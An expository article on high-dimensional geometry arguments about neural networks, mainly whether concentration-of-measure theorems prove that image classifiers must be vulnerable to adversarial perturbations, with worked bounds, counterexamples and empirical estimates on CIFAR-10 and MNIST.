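# Which high-dimensional geometry arguments constrain neural networks, and which mislead

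## What is a high-dimensional geometry argument?

A high-dimensional geometry argument starts from a mathematical fact about spaces with very many coordinates and draws a conclusion about a neural network. Researchers have used such arguments to explain why a tiny change to a picture can make a network misread it, and how a language model might represent more concepts than its vectors have coordinates. Most of the underlying mathematics is older than neural networks. *Blessing of dimensionality* (Gorban and Tyukin, 2018) traces it to the physics of gases around 1900, where the large number of molecules keeps averages almost perfectly steady.

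### Pictures, texts and networks as lists of numbers

A vector is a list of numbers, and the dimension of a space is the length of the lists in it. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has a red, a green and a blue brightness at every pixel, so it is a vector of 3,072 numbers, or one point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Text can be turned into vectors in several ways. Wegner (2021), in *Lecture Notes on High-Dimensional Data*, counts how often each of the 273,000 words in the Oxford dictionary occurs, which turns any English text into a point in 273,000 dimensions but discards the word order. Language models instead cut the text into short pieces, called tokens, and look up a vector for each one. These vectors often have a few thousand coordinates, and 4,096 is a common number.

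A neural network turns one vector into another in stages called layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, using a table of adjustable weights, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. The results are the layer's activations. A classifier is a network whose last layer picks one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "lorry".

To train a network, a program starts with random weights, measures the network's error on some examples, moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) formally defines the problem of learning from labelled examples using a probability distribution over pairs of input and label, a loss function that measures error, and a class of functions to choose from. The weights, listed in a row, also form a vector, with millions or billions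 of coordinates. So inputs, activations and weights are all vectors in high-dimensional spaces, though not in the same space.

### How large is a change?

Many of the arguments concern small changes to an input, and "small" has at least three meanings. Take a picture stored as d numbers, called coordinates, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The Euclidean distance, or L2 norm, of a change is its straight-line length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the coordinates. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any coordinate. The mean squared error per pixel is the squared Euclidean distance divided by d, though this is strictly an average over coordinates, since a colour pixel has three.

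The conversion between them depends on d. The Euclidean distance is never less than the L∞ norm and never more than √d times it, and it reaches the upper limit when every coordinate changes by the same amount. Take a change of 8/255, or eight steps on the usual 256-step brightness scale, applied to every number in a picture:

| Picture | Numbers (d) | Largest change | Euclidean distance | Mean squared error |
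|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 colour | 3,072 | 0.031 | 1.7 | 0.001 |
| 224 × 224 colour | 150,528 | 0.031 | 12.2 | 0.001 |

These two changes look much the same to the eye, but the Euclidean distance is seven times greater for the larger picture. A change with a Euclidean size of 1 can take one colour channel of one pixel from black to full brightness. Spread evenly, a change of that size moves each number by about 4.6 steps out of 255 in the smaller picture and by less than one step in the larger. A claim that an attack or bound has "size 1" therefore means little without the norm and the dimension.

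### Three facts about many dimensions

Shrinking a d-dimensional shape by a fraction ε in every direction multiplies its volume by (1 − ε)^d, which Wegner bounds above by e^(−εd). If ε is 1 per cent, a three-dimensional box keeps 97 per cent of its volume, a 100-dimensional box keeps 37 per cent, and a 3,072-dimensional box keeps about 4 parts in 100 trillion. A ball's volume shrinks by the same factor, so nearly all of a high-dimensional ball lies just under its surface. The lecture notes *Surprises in high dimensions* illustrate this with an orange that has almost nothing left once peeled.

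Three-dimensional pictures are unreliable in high dimensions, even for people who teach the subject. *Surprises in high dimensions* places almost all of a high-dimensional cube's volume in its corners, whereas Wegner finds almost none there. The two calculations are compatible because they define "corner" differently. The first counts everything outside the largest ball that fits in the cube, while Wegner counts only a small cube at each vertex. Calculating distances is safer than relying on pictures. In a 3,072-dimensional cube that runs from −1 to 1 along each axis, the largest ball has radius 1, the vertices lie 55 from the centre, and a random point lies about 32 from the centre, far from both the ball and the vertices.

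The second fact is that two random unit vectors (vectors of length 1) in d dimensions, with every direction equally likely, have an inner product whose typical size is 1/√d. The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. For unit vectors, it equals the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Rotating the space doesn't change the inner product, so we can assume the first vector points along the first axis. The inner product is then the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, and no axis is special, so each square averages 1/d and each coordinate has a typical size of 1/√d.

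In three dimensions, the inner product of two random unit vectors has a typical size of 0.58, which is far from perpendicular. In 4,096 dimensions the typical size is 0.016, which puts the vectors within about one degree of a right angle. Gorban and Tyukin quote an inequality showing that the inner product reaches a size of ε with probability at most 2e^(−dε²/2), where d is the number of dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, fewer than three random pairs in a billion therefore reach 0.1. Because large inner products are so rare, a space can hold far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions.

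Lengths and distances also cluster around predictable values. For each dimension tested, Wegner drew 100 random points whose coordinates were independent and normally distributed with variance 1. In 10,000 dimensions, the points' average length was 100.03 (the predicted value, √d, is 100), and the average distance between two points was 141.50 (predicted 141.42). The spread around these averages was about one unit or less and did not grow with the dimension, so the distances become almost equal relative to their size as the dimension increases.

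The third fact is concentration of measure, which means that in many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point lies close to any set that holds a sizeable share of the probability. For example, if all points on the surface of a ball of radius 1 are equally likely, the northern hemisphere holds half the probability. Suppose we extend it to include every point no more than 0.1 below the equator. In three dimensions, the extended region covers 55 per cent of the surface. In 3,072 dimensions, the inequality above shows that it misses fewer than one point in four million.

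By Lévy's isoperimetric theorem, no set covering half of the sphere grows less than a hemisphere does when all the points within a given distance are added to it. The lecture *The thin shell theorem and the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma* uses this theorem to show that any quantity that changes slowly from point to point on a high-dimensional sphere is nearly constant over almost all of it.

### From a theorem to a network

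Nearly all these arguments reach a conclusion about a network from two premises. The first is a theorem about points drawn from some probability distribution. The second is the claim that the network's data, activations or weights follow that distribution, or come close enough to it.

The sphere makes a convenient example. Suppose a classifier gives the label "cat" to half the points on that 3,072-dimensional sphere. By the theorem, almost every other point lies within roughly 0.1 of a "cat" point. If pictures were spread evenly over the sphere, it would follow that a small change could turn nearly any picture into a "cat", whatever the classifier's design and however long its training. The first step is proved and the last is plain logic. Everything depends on the "if", and the same goes for arguments about random directions inside a layer or about the volume of good solutions among all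 possible weights. (A few results, such as the fact that d dimensions hold at most d mutually perpendicular directions, cover every arrangement of vectors and need no distribution at all.)

Photographs show how badly the middle step can go wrong. Suppose a computer chooses the brightness of each pixel in a grey 256 by 256 picture independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The picture's average brightness will almost certainly be close to one half, because the 65,536 independent errors largely cancel out. Only about one picture in 100,000 misses by more than 0.005. This is an example of concentration of measure. It holds for these random pictures but not for photographs, because a photograph of a snowfield is much brighter on average than one of a street at night.

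The theorem does not apply to photographs because they do not come from that distribution. Graham and Field (2009), in *Natural Images*, describe how neighbouring points in a natural scene tend to have similar brightness, so a photograph does not have 65,536 independent errors that would cancel. Ruderman (1994), in *The statistics of natural images*, remarks that random images made by computer practically never contain a natural scene, or even a tree.

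Graham and Field roughly estimate how rarely random pixels resemble a natural scene, using patches of 8 by 8 pixels. With 256 grey levels there are 2^512 possible patches, about 10^154, all equally likely if the pixels are random. Natural patches carry an estimated 40 per cent of the information that random ones do, so Graham and Field calculate that about one random patch in 10^90 would have the basic statistics of a natural scene. The exact figure depends on an estimate of the true distribution, which nobody knows in full, but no plausible correction would make such a patch likely to occur by chance.

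Sometimes the middle step holds by construction. When an experimenter adds random noise to a photograph, theorems about the noise's distribution apply exactly to the noise, because the experimenter chose that distribution, though they don't apply to the photograph itself. Theorems about random draws also apply to a network's weights before training, because a program has just drawn them at random. Training then changes the weights in ways that depend on the data and the training procedure, so whether they still behave like random draws has to be measured.

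### Two ways of filling little space

Ruderman compares the distribution of natural images to beer foam, a thin mesh of fluid running through mostly empty space. The comparison covers two properties that are easy to confuse. The first is localization, which means that almost all of the distribution's probability lies in a region of exponentially small volume. Some papers call such a distribution "concentrated", which is confusing because concentration of measure is a different concept.

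The other property is the number of ways in which the data can vary. Suppose we photograph a vase on a turntable, in colour, at 32 by 32 pixels. Each photograph has 3,072 coordinates, so the ambient dimension is 3,072. But only the angle of the turntable changes, so the photographs lie on a single closed curve, and their intrinsic dimension is 1. If we also vary the brightness of the lamp, the photographs lie on a surface, and their intrinsic dimension is 2. *Manifold Learning*, a set of research notes, describes the general case as data lying on or near a smooth, curved structure with fewer dimensions than the space around it. Machine learning researchers usually call this structure the data manifold. For real photographs, its existence is a hypothesis, and its dimension has to be estimated.

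Small volume does not imply few dimensions. If each pixel's brightness is chosen at random from all but the darkest and lightest half per cent of the range, the possible pictures fill a cube with sides 1 per cent shorter than the full cube's. By the first of the three facts, this smaller cube has about 4 parts in 100 trillion of the full cube's volume. Its pictures are therefore localized, but they still vary in 3,072 independent ways and look like television static.

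The distinction matters because the theorems depend on a dimension d, and for real data it is often unclear which dimension to use. Random unit vectors in 4,096 dimensions have inner products with a typical magnitude of 1/√4,096, or about 0.016. If the vectors all lie in a 16-dimensional subspace, and are random within it, the typical magnitude is 1/√16, or 0.25. Using d = 4,096 because each vector has 4,096 coordinates would then underestimate the overlap by a factor of sixteen.

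## Does concentration of measure prove that every classifier can be fooled?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it, although its true class stays the same. *Can We Rely on AI?* (Higham, 2023) shows a typical one, in which a network correctly labels a photograph of a golden retriever but answers "cabbage butterfly" after a change too small to see. Researchers have published many defences against such changes, and attackers have broken most of them. In 2018 several groups proposed an explanation, using the sphere argument from the previous section to prove that, for some distributions of inputs, no classifier can be robust.

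The theorems are correct, except for a wrong constant in one of them. How much they prove about a real classifier depends on how its inputs are distributed and what counts as fooling it.

### Two concentric spheres

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018; first circulated as *Adversarial Spheres*) introduces a task simple enough to analyse exactly. Each input is a random point on one of two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. The classifier must identify which sphere the point is on, which can be determined from the point's distance to the centre.

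In 500 dimensions, they trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. But an attack program that started from random points on the inner sphere and moved along its surface found errors an average of only 0.18 away, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The attack never left the sphere, so the test could in principle have drawn every error it found. This is a counterexample to the assumption, used by some defences, that adversarial examples always lie off the data manifold.

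Errors on a high-dimensional sphere can be rare and still lie close to most points. Suppose a classifier gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong. The average distance from a random point to the nearest error is largest when the errors form a cap, meaning all the points above some line of latitude. In n dimensions, the height of a random point above the equator is roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1/√n. A cap with share μ therefore starts at a height of about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Most points lie close to the equator, so this height is also roughly the average distance to the cap, and thus roughly the largest average distance possible for any classifier with that error rate.

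In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1 per cent limits the average distance to about 0.10. Reducing the error rate ten-thousandfold, to one in a million, raises that limit only to about 0.21.

Gilmer and colleagues compared this limit with 60 trained networks of three designs, the largest with 29 million parameters. At every error rate they could measure, the average distance to the nearest error was close to the limit. On this task, then, the networks' errors are about as far away as their error rates allow, and there is no further flaw to explain. (The comparison leaves out the most accurate networks, whose error rates were too low to estimate from a million points.)

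A robust classifier for the task exists, and one network learned it. This network squares weighted sums of the coordinates and adds them up, so its boundary is an ellipsoid described by 500 coefficients. It makes no errors if and only if every coefficient lies between 0.59 and 1. All 500 ended up in that range when the training data was unlimited. After training on a million points, at least 325 fell outside it, but the network still made no errors on 20 million random test points, because the errors in the coefficients cancel out on a typical point. Even when the researchers started the network from a setting with no errors, ordinary training soon produced adversarial examples, because it improved the average loss while making the worst case worse.

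On the MNIST images of handwritten digits, however, the error rate alone does not force errors to be as close as they are. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1 per cent of the data and lies an average of 6.59 from the images. An ordinary network with a 0.7 per cent error rate had errors at an average distance of 1.3.

### The proof for one sphere

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, proved a theorem that holds even if the classifier makes no errors. The inputs lie on a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, and the classifier gives every point of the sphere a label. The theorem applies to any class, say "cat", whose label covers at most half of the sphere. With two or more classes, there is always such a class. Real cats need not be spread evenly, and V is the density at their densest point divided by the density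 they would have if spread evenly over the whole sphere.

The proof has four steps, with distances measured along the surface:

1. The label "cat" covers at most half the sphere, so the region with other labels covers at least half.
2. Expand that region by a distance ε. By Lévy's theorem it grows at least as much as a hemisphere would, and an expanded hemisphere covers at least 1 − √(π/8) · e^(−(n−1)ε²/2) of the surface.
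3. Call a cat safe if the classifier labels it correctly and no change of size ε or less alters the label. Safe cats must lie outside the expanded region, so they have at most √(π/8) · e^(−(n−1)ε²/2) of the surface to themselves.
4. The probability that a random cat falls in a region is at most V times the region's share of the surface. A random cat is therefore safe with probability at most V · √(π/8) · e^(−(n−1)ε²/2).

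All the other cats are either already misclassified or within ε of a point that the classifier labels differently. The proof does not use the shape of the "cat" region or the way the classifier works, so the result covers every classifier.

For n = 3,072, as in a small colour picture, and ε = 0.1, safe points occupy at most about 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ of the surface. If cats are evenly spread, fewer than one in seven million is safe. But if V is 10⁷, the same formula gives an upper bound of 1.3 on the probability that a cat is safe. Every probability is at most 1, so this bound is true but rules nothing out, and is called vacuous.

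A density ten million times the uniform density is a factor of only about 1.005 per dimension in 3,072 dimensions. Suppose cats evenly fill the part of the sphere more than 0.094 above the equator, and dogs evenly fill the matching part below it. Each class stretches from its pole to within about five and a half degrees of the equator. In three dimensions, that region would cover most of a hemisphere, but in 3,072 dimensions it covers only about one ten-millionth of the sphere's surface, so V is about 10⁷. A classifier that labels the two hemispheres "cat" and "dog" is always right, and no change smaller than 0.09 to a cat or dog can alter its answer.

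### From the sphere to the cube

Images with pixel brightnesses between 0 and 1 fill a cube, not the surface of a sphere. For the cube, Shafahi and colleagues start from points whose coordinates are independent and normally distributed. Among sets of equal probability under this distribution, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat cut) grows least when expanded. Applying the normal distribution function Φ to each coordinate spreads the points evenly over the cube. The slope of Φ is never more than 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, so distances shrink to at most 0.4 times their old values. Any set that fills half the cube, expanded by a Euclidean distance ε, therefore misses at most e^(−πε²)/(2πε) of the cube. As before, multiplying this bound by U, the peak density of the class, gives an upper limit on the probability that a random member of the class is safe.

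The published theorem has 2π instead of π in the exponent. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) correct this in a footnote to *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, using the original paper's proof. At ε = 1, the correction raises the largest possible share of safe points from 0.03 per cent to 0.7 per cent. The argument still holds, but the printed formula overstates the result.

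The corrected formula does not contain the dimension n, so at ε = 2, safe points fill at most 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ of the cube in any dimension. The dimension matters only because a change of fixed length is harder to see when it is spread over more coordinates.

Density matters as much here as on the sphere. Suppose the pictures evenly fill a slightly smaller cube, with sides half a per cent shorter, and each of two classes takes up half of it. In 3,072 dimensions, the density of each class is nearly ten million, and the bound at ε = 2 is vacuous. But if we stretch the smaller cube to full size, the density of each class drops to 2, and the theorem shows that in at least one of the classes fewer than one picture in a million is safe. The cats and dogs on the sphere also had a density of about ten million, and they were safe from small changes, so we can't infer from a vacuous bound whether pictures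 are safe.

### Other distributions

The sphere and the cube are two examples of a more general result. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) showed that if inputs come from a distribution with concentration of measure, any classifier with some error has misclassified points close to almost every input.

Suppose a classifier gets 1 per cent of inputs wrong, and suppose that expanding any set holding at least half the probability by a distance b makes it cover more than 99 per cent. If at least half the inputs lay farther than b from every error, expanding that set by b would cover more than 99 per cent of the probability, so it would include some errors. Those errors would then lie within b of inputs in the original set, which is a contradiction. So more than half of all inputs lie within b of an error. Expanding this majority by b shows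 that more than 99 per cent of inputs lie within 2b of an error. On the sphere in 3,072 dimensions, 2b is about 0.104.

The theorem applies to points spread evenly over a sphere, ball or cube, to normally distributed points, and to any inputs made of many independent parts, if distance is the number of parts changed. The last group includes random strings of bits, for which Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) calculated sharper figures in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*. If a classifier gets 1 per cent of random 10,000-bit strings wrong, an attacker who may flip about 117 bits can reach a misclassified string from half of all inputs, and one who may flip about 234 can do so from 99 per cent. They add that neither their theorem nor the others known at the time covered the distributions that produce images or speech.

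Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, tried to model real pictures more closely. They assume that the pictures come from a generator, a function that turns d independent, normally distributed numbers into an image. They also assume that the generator is smooth, so that moving its input by a distance t changes the picture by at most L times t. A classifier that labels the pictures also labels the generator's inputs. If no class has more than half the probability, the half-space result from the cube proof shows that for more than 80 per cent of inputs, a step of length 2 is enough to reach another label. That step changes the picture by at most 2L.

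To judge whether 2L is small, Fawzi and colleagues rescale the pictures to have the same average length as the generator's inputs, which is about √d, where d is the number of inputs. If L is 1, a change of 2L is about 20 per cent of a picture's length for d = 100, and 2 per cent for d = 10,000. The number of pixels does not enter the calculation. The result also holds if the generator is only approximately right, with an extra term for the mismatch.

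The same paper compares the theorem with trained networks, using a generator with d = 100 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The theorem implies that at least a quarter of the pictures change label under some change of no more than 10 per cent of their length. A change of about 0.02 per cent was enough for two ordinary networks, and 0.2 per cent was enough for a network with adversarial training, which means training on attacked pictures. These networks were 50 to 500 times more fragile than the theorem requires, so this kind of geometry explains little of their weakness and does not rule out much more robust classifiers.

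### Three meanings of "fooled"

The theorems don't all use the same definition of an adversarial example. Diochnos and colleagues distinguish three, according to which label the classifier's answer on the changed input has to differ from:

| Definition | The answer on the changed input differs from | Possible for a perfect classifier? |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | the classifier's answer on the original input | Yes |
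| Corrupted instance | the true label of the original input | Yes |
| Error region | the true label of the changed input | No |

The three definitions agree if the classifier was right about the original and the change is too small to alter the true class. Both conditions usually hold for invisible changes to photographs. When either fails, the definitions can give very different answers. Diochnos and colleagues study rules that answer "yes" only if every bit on a certain list is 1. Suppose the true rule lists 4 bits and a classifier has learned a rule that lists 100. On random inputs, changing the classifier's answer takes 50 bit flips on average, but reaching an input it gets wrong never takes more than 5.

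The theorems of Gilmer and colleagues and of Mahloujifar and colleagues use the error-region definition, so they don't constrain a classifier that makes no errors. (Mahloujifar and colleagues prove a separate version for prediction change in an appendix.) Fawzi and colleagues use prediction change and Shafahi and colleagues use corrupted instance, so their results do cover perfect classifiers, but these results establish less than they seem to.

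Suppose points are spread evenly over the unit sphere in 3,072 dimensions, every northern point really is a cat, every southern point really is a dog, and a classifier labels them all correctly. Nearly every cat lies within 0.1 of the equator, so a small step south turns it into a dog, and the classifier correctly changes its answer. The theorem of Shafahi and colleagues applies here, and under their definition nearly every cat has an adversarial example, even though the classifier is never fooled.

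The hemisphere example generalizes because the true labelling is itself a classifier, so a theorem about every classifier applies to it too. Whenever the inputs are spread out enough for the theorem to guarantee that most of a class is vulnerable, small changes must often alter the true class as well. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if natural images came from a smooth generator with very many inputs, small changes would fool people too. If people are in fact hard to fool, natural images cannot come from such a generator, and so they don't meet the theorem's assumptions.

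The error-region definition avoids that problem, but it can count an attack as successful even when the classifier's answer never changes. Suppose a classifier for the same cats and dogs is right everywhere except on a cap around the north pole, which holds 1 per cent of all points and which it labels "dog". Nearly every real dog lies within about 0.1 of this cap. An attacker who moves a dog there has turned it into a cat that the classifier still calls a dog. In the everyday meaning of a successful attack, the true class stays the same and the answer is wrong. To match that, the classifier's answer on the changed input has to differ from the true labels of both the original and the changed input. None of the theorems above guarantees this without a further assumption about how the true classes are arranged.

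### What the theorems assume

Higham points out that we can get around an "inevitability" result like these by making just one of its assumptions fail. These results depend mainly on four assumptions.

The cube theorem requires the inputs to be spread out. If all the pictures of a class lie exactly on a surface with fewer dimensions than the cube, their density is infinite and the theorem is vacuous for a change of any size. Shafahi and colleagues suggest adding a little random noise to every picture, so that the class fills some volume and its density becomes finite. The density can still be far too high, as Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found for the photographs they measured. The theorem of Fawzi and colleagues has no density condition, but it requires a smooth generator with many inputs.

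The proof applies to classifiers that must label every point in the cube, including the static that makes up nearly all of it. If a classifier can answer "don't know", it can reserve its class labels for a small part of the space, and the proof then doesn't show that an attacker can turn one class into another. The attacker might still be able to push pictures into the "don't know" region, which would make the classifier less useful but not wrong.

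The theorem's strength also depends on how distance is measured. In the cube, it is strong for Euclidean distance but weak for the L∞ norm, which limits the change to each number separately. If the cube is cut in half across one axis, expanding one half by 8/255 in the L∞ norm increases its share of the cube from 50 per cent to only 53, in any dimension. The theorem is also strong when the attacker may change a few numbers by any amount. If inputs are spread evenly through a cube with 3,072 dimensions, an attacker can succeed on 99 per cent of them by changing 128 numbers. None of these distances measures how noticeable a change is to a person.

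The theorems so far prove only that a nearby point with another label exists, and it may also be hard to find. For inputs made of independent parts, later work gives an efficient way to find such a point, and *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) extends this to any classifier whose error rate is not negligibly small.

Finally, the error-region theorems require an error rate above zero, but a tiny one is enough. On the sphere in 3,072 dimensions, if a classifier misclassifies one point in a trillion, 99 per cent of all points still lie within 0.19 of an error. Testing on an ordinary test set could not distinguish this classifier from a perfect one, to which the theorems do not apply.

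## Do real images meet the conditions of those theorems?

The impossibility theorems assume that any sizeable region of the input space would contain most of the probability if expanded slightly. Researchers can test this on real images without a formula for their distribution, because a single sizeable region whose probability barely grows under that expansion would refute it.

### Searching for a region that barely grows

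Suppose a classifier gets 5 per cent of pictures wrong. Under the error-region definition, the share of pictures at risk is the size of the expanded error region. Among classifiers with the same error rate, this share is smallest when the errors occupy the region that grows least.

Nobody can check every possible region, but any region a search finds gives an upper bound on the unavoidable risk. If a region holding 5 per cent of the pictures grows to hold 18 per cent, that risk is at most 18 per cent. A better search might reduce that figure.

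Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) ran such a search in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*. For L∞ changes, their program used each picture's distance to its 50th nearest neighbour to find the pictures in the most crowded parts of the training set. It grouped these into clusters, drew a box around each cluster, and treated everything outside the boxes as the error region. A small change cannot move a picture from deep inside a box into that region. They then measured the region on test pictures, which they had used only to choose the number of boxes. On CIFAR-10, 5.94 per cent of the test pictures were in the error region, and 18.13 per cent were in it or could be moved into it by a change of at most 8/255.

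They also repeated the search at roughly the error rates of the most robust networks of the time:

| Pictures | Size of change | Error rate, region / network | Region after expansion | Network's failures under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 (L∞) | 14.22% / 12.70% | 29.21% | 52.96% |
| MNIST | 0.3 (L∞) | 1.35% / 1.20% | 8.28% | 10.70% |
| MNIST | 1.5 (Euclidean) | 1.08% / 1.00% | 2.12% | 20.00% |

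On CIFAR-10, concentration of measure makes at most 29 of the 53 percentage points of failure unavoidable. Mahloujifar and colleagues took the small gap in the second row to mean that the MNIST network was close to the limit. This is doubtful because 8.28 per cent is only an upper bound on the unavoidable risk, which could be far lower. When changes to the same digits are measured by Euclidean distance, the gap is almost tenfold.

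If images filled the cube evenly, the half-space argument behind the cube theorem shows that any region holding 5.12 per cent of them would hold at least 79 per cent when expanded by a Euclidean distance of 0.98. On CIFAR-10, Mahloujifar and colleagues found a region that grew from 5.12 per cent to only 6.56 per cent with the same expansion. So the theorem's model of the data is badly wrong for these photographs.

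### Why photographs concentrate so weakly

One simple explanation is that average brightness is nearly constant across random pictures but not across photographs. An L∞ change of 8/255 can shift average brightness by up to 0.031, which is six standard deviations for random pictures with 3,072 coordinates. More than 99.99 per cent of these pictures are therefore within that L∞ distance of a picture in the brightest 5 per cent.

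Suppose the average brightness of photographs is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.12, a figure invented for this example. The same expansion then enlarges the set of the brightest 5 per cent of photographs to only about 8 per cent.

A half-space is the set of images on one side of a flat cut, such as the brightest 5 per cent. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, searched for the half-space that grows least under perturbation, allowing cuts in any direction. For CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, this raised the estimate of attainable robustness from about 82 per cent to more than 93 per cent.

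They also worked out the case of normally distributed data with a different spread in each direction. If a region holds a share α of such data, expanding it by a Euclidean distance ε makes it cover at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε/σ),

where σ is the standard deviation in the direction in which the data vary most. A half-space perpendicular to that direction grows by exactly this amount. The number of dimensions does not appear in the formula. Data with 3,072 coordinates can concentrate as weakly as data with one, provided they vary widely in a single direction. Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration is not the main cause of adversarial vulnerability on the image sets they tested.

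### Errors in plausible places

A classifier is unlikely to make all its errors on the brightest pictures. Zhang and Evans (2021) raise this objection to the earlier searches, including their own, in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*. Their example has two classes that form two normally distributed clouds. The region that grows least lies on the far side of one cloud, where almost any sensible rule classifies correctly, whereas real classifiers make their mistakes near the boundary between the clouds.

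So Zhang and Evans restricted the search to regions where people disagree about the label. Several people had already labelled each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures. If a share p of them chose the official label and a share q chose the most popular alternative, the picture's uncertainty score is 1 − p + q. The score is 0 if everyone chose the official label, 1 if another label was equally popular, and 2 if everyone chose the same other label. The average score is below 0.1 for all test pictures, but between 0.17 and 0.23 for those that the leading robust networks misclassified. Zhang and Evans therefore required the error region to have an average score of at least 0.17.

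At an error rate of 8 per cent, this requirement lowered the estimate of attainable robustness from 90 per cent to about 82. The best network of the time reached 66 per cent. Zhang and Evans describe 82 per cent as the most one can hope for, which is a little too strong because their search is a heuristic, and a better one might find a plausible region that grows less.

Ambiguous pictures don't explain most of the failures either. When Zhang and Evans let one robust network skip the 2 per cent of pictures with the highest ambiguity scores, its accuracy under attack rose only from 59.5 to 60.4 per cent. Without skipping, the network failed on 40.5 per cent of the test pictures, but fewer than 20 per cent of them score 0.1 or higher, so at least half of its failures must have been on pictures whose labels people hardly dispute.

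Networks have improved since then. *RobustBench* (2020) is a public leaderboard that tests defences with a standard set of attacks. In July 2026, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed the 98 CIFAR-10 networks that the leaderboard listed for changes of 8/255. Their robust accuracy, the share of pictures they still classify correctly under attack, averaged 53.44 per cent. The best network scored 75.28 per cent under attack and 93.6 per cent on unchanged pictures.

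That network has an ordinary error rate of 6.4 per cent and fails on 24.7 per cent of attacked pictures. The second figure is consistent with the 29.21 per cent in the table, which was an upper bound for a higher error rate. The unavoidable risk is at most about 10 per cent when the error rate is 8 per cent, so it cannot exceed that at 6.4 per cent. Concentration therefore leaves at least 14 or 15 percentage points of the failures unexplained. If the errors have to fall on ambiguous pictures, the bound on unavoidable risk rises to about 18 per cent, which leaves about 7 points unexplained.

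The error rate also varies between classifiers. The best ordinary network in Bunzel's comparison misclassifies only 0.5 per cent of unchanged pictures, and the limit would be lower for a robust classifier with the same error rate.

All these estimates concern regions, not trained networks. If a region barely grows, a robust classifier with those errors is geometrically possible, but a training method might still be unable to find one.

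### What a robust classifier requires

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, approached the question from the other side, by asking what must be true of the data if a robust classifier exists. Their first theorem is that at least one class must be localized. (They use the word "concentrated" for this.)

Scale the pictures so that they fit inside a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions, and suppose that a classifier withstands every Euclidean change of size ε on all but a share δ of the pictures. The proof runs as follows:

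1. For at least one class, say "cat", all but a share δ of the pictures are safe.
2. The safe cats lie in the region labelled "cat", at least ε from its edge, so they occupy a shrunken version of that region.
3. By the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, a theorem about how volumes grow when shapes are expanded, the shrunken version has at most (1 − ε)^n times the original volume.

With ε = 0.01 and n = 3,072, nearly all the cat pictures therefore occupy at most 4 parts in 100 trillion of the region labelled "cat". If the K classes are equally common, every class must be localized in this way, except for at most a fraction Kδ of its pictures.

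Pal and colleagues infer that natural images are probably localized, because people recognise photographs robustly. But a trivial classifier can also satisfy the theorem. Suppose 95 per cent of the pictures show dogs and 5 per cent show cats. A classifier that always answers "dog" is right 95 per cent of the time, however an attacker changes the pictures and however widely the dogs are spread. It labels the whole ball "dog", so the theorem implies only that the dogs lie at least ε from the ball's surface, which the proof already assumes.

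Localization doesn't guarantee robustness either, because cats and dogs might occupy the same tiny region. Pal and colleagues therefore also require the classes to be separated. Each class must have a set that holds all but a share δ of its pictures, and at most a share γ of the class may lie within 2ε of the other classes' sets. A classifier then exists that fails on at most a share δ + γ of pictures under changes of size ε. It labels everything within ε of the cat set "cat" and everything within ε of the dog set "dog", and γ accounts for the few pictures near where these regions overlap.

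This construction uses the distances between the sets and never their volumes. Separation makes the classifier robust, and small volume is mostly a by-product.

Their example uses the sphere from the impossibility theorem. The first class lies within 0.1 of a point P on the sphere, measured along the surface, and is concentrated near P so that every distance from 0 to 0.1 is equally likely. The second class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. The first class has infinite density at P, which makes the theorem's bound vacuous.

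Pal and colleagues separate the classes with a flat boundary at distance 0.1 from P. A change of 0.01 can push a tenth of the first class across this boundary but almost none of the second, because nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere lies about 1.57 from P. If the boundary is moved out to 0.8 in 3,072 dimensions, the whole first class and more than 99.99 per cent of the second stay on the correct side under any change smaller than 0.7.

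### Volume at several resolutions

To find out whether real classes are localized, and what happens as pictures get larger, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues assembled three sets of images:

- VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed.
- Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes.
- ResynthDB has 17,411 pictures made by ten image generators, and the task is to tell which generator made each one.

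This study shrank large images, so the number of coordinates changed while the subject stayed the same. Earlier comparisons often used different subjects at different sizes, or enlarged small images by copying pixels.

To estimate a class's volume, the researchers drew a box around all its pictures, with sides along the directions in which the class varies most and least. They wrote the volume as e^(−λn), where n is the number of coordinates and λ is a localization exponent, so the typical side of the box has length e^(−λ). The full cube has volume 1, so if λ is positive and does not shrink as n grows, the volume is exponentially small in n.

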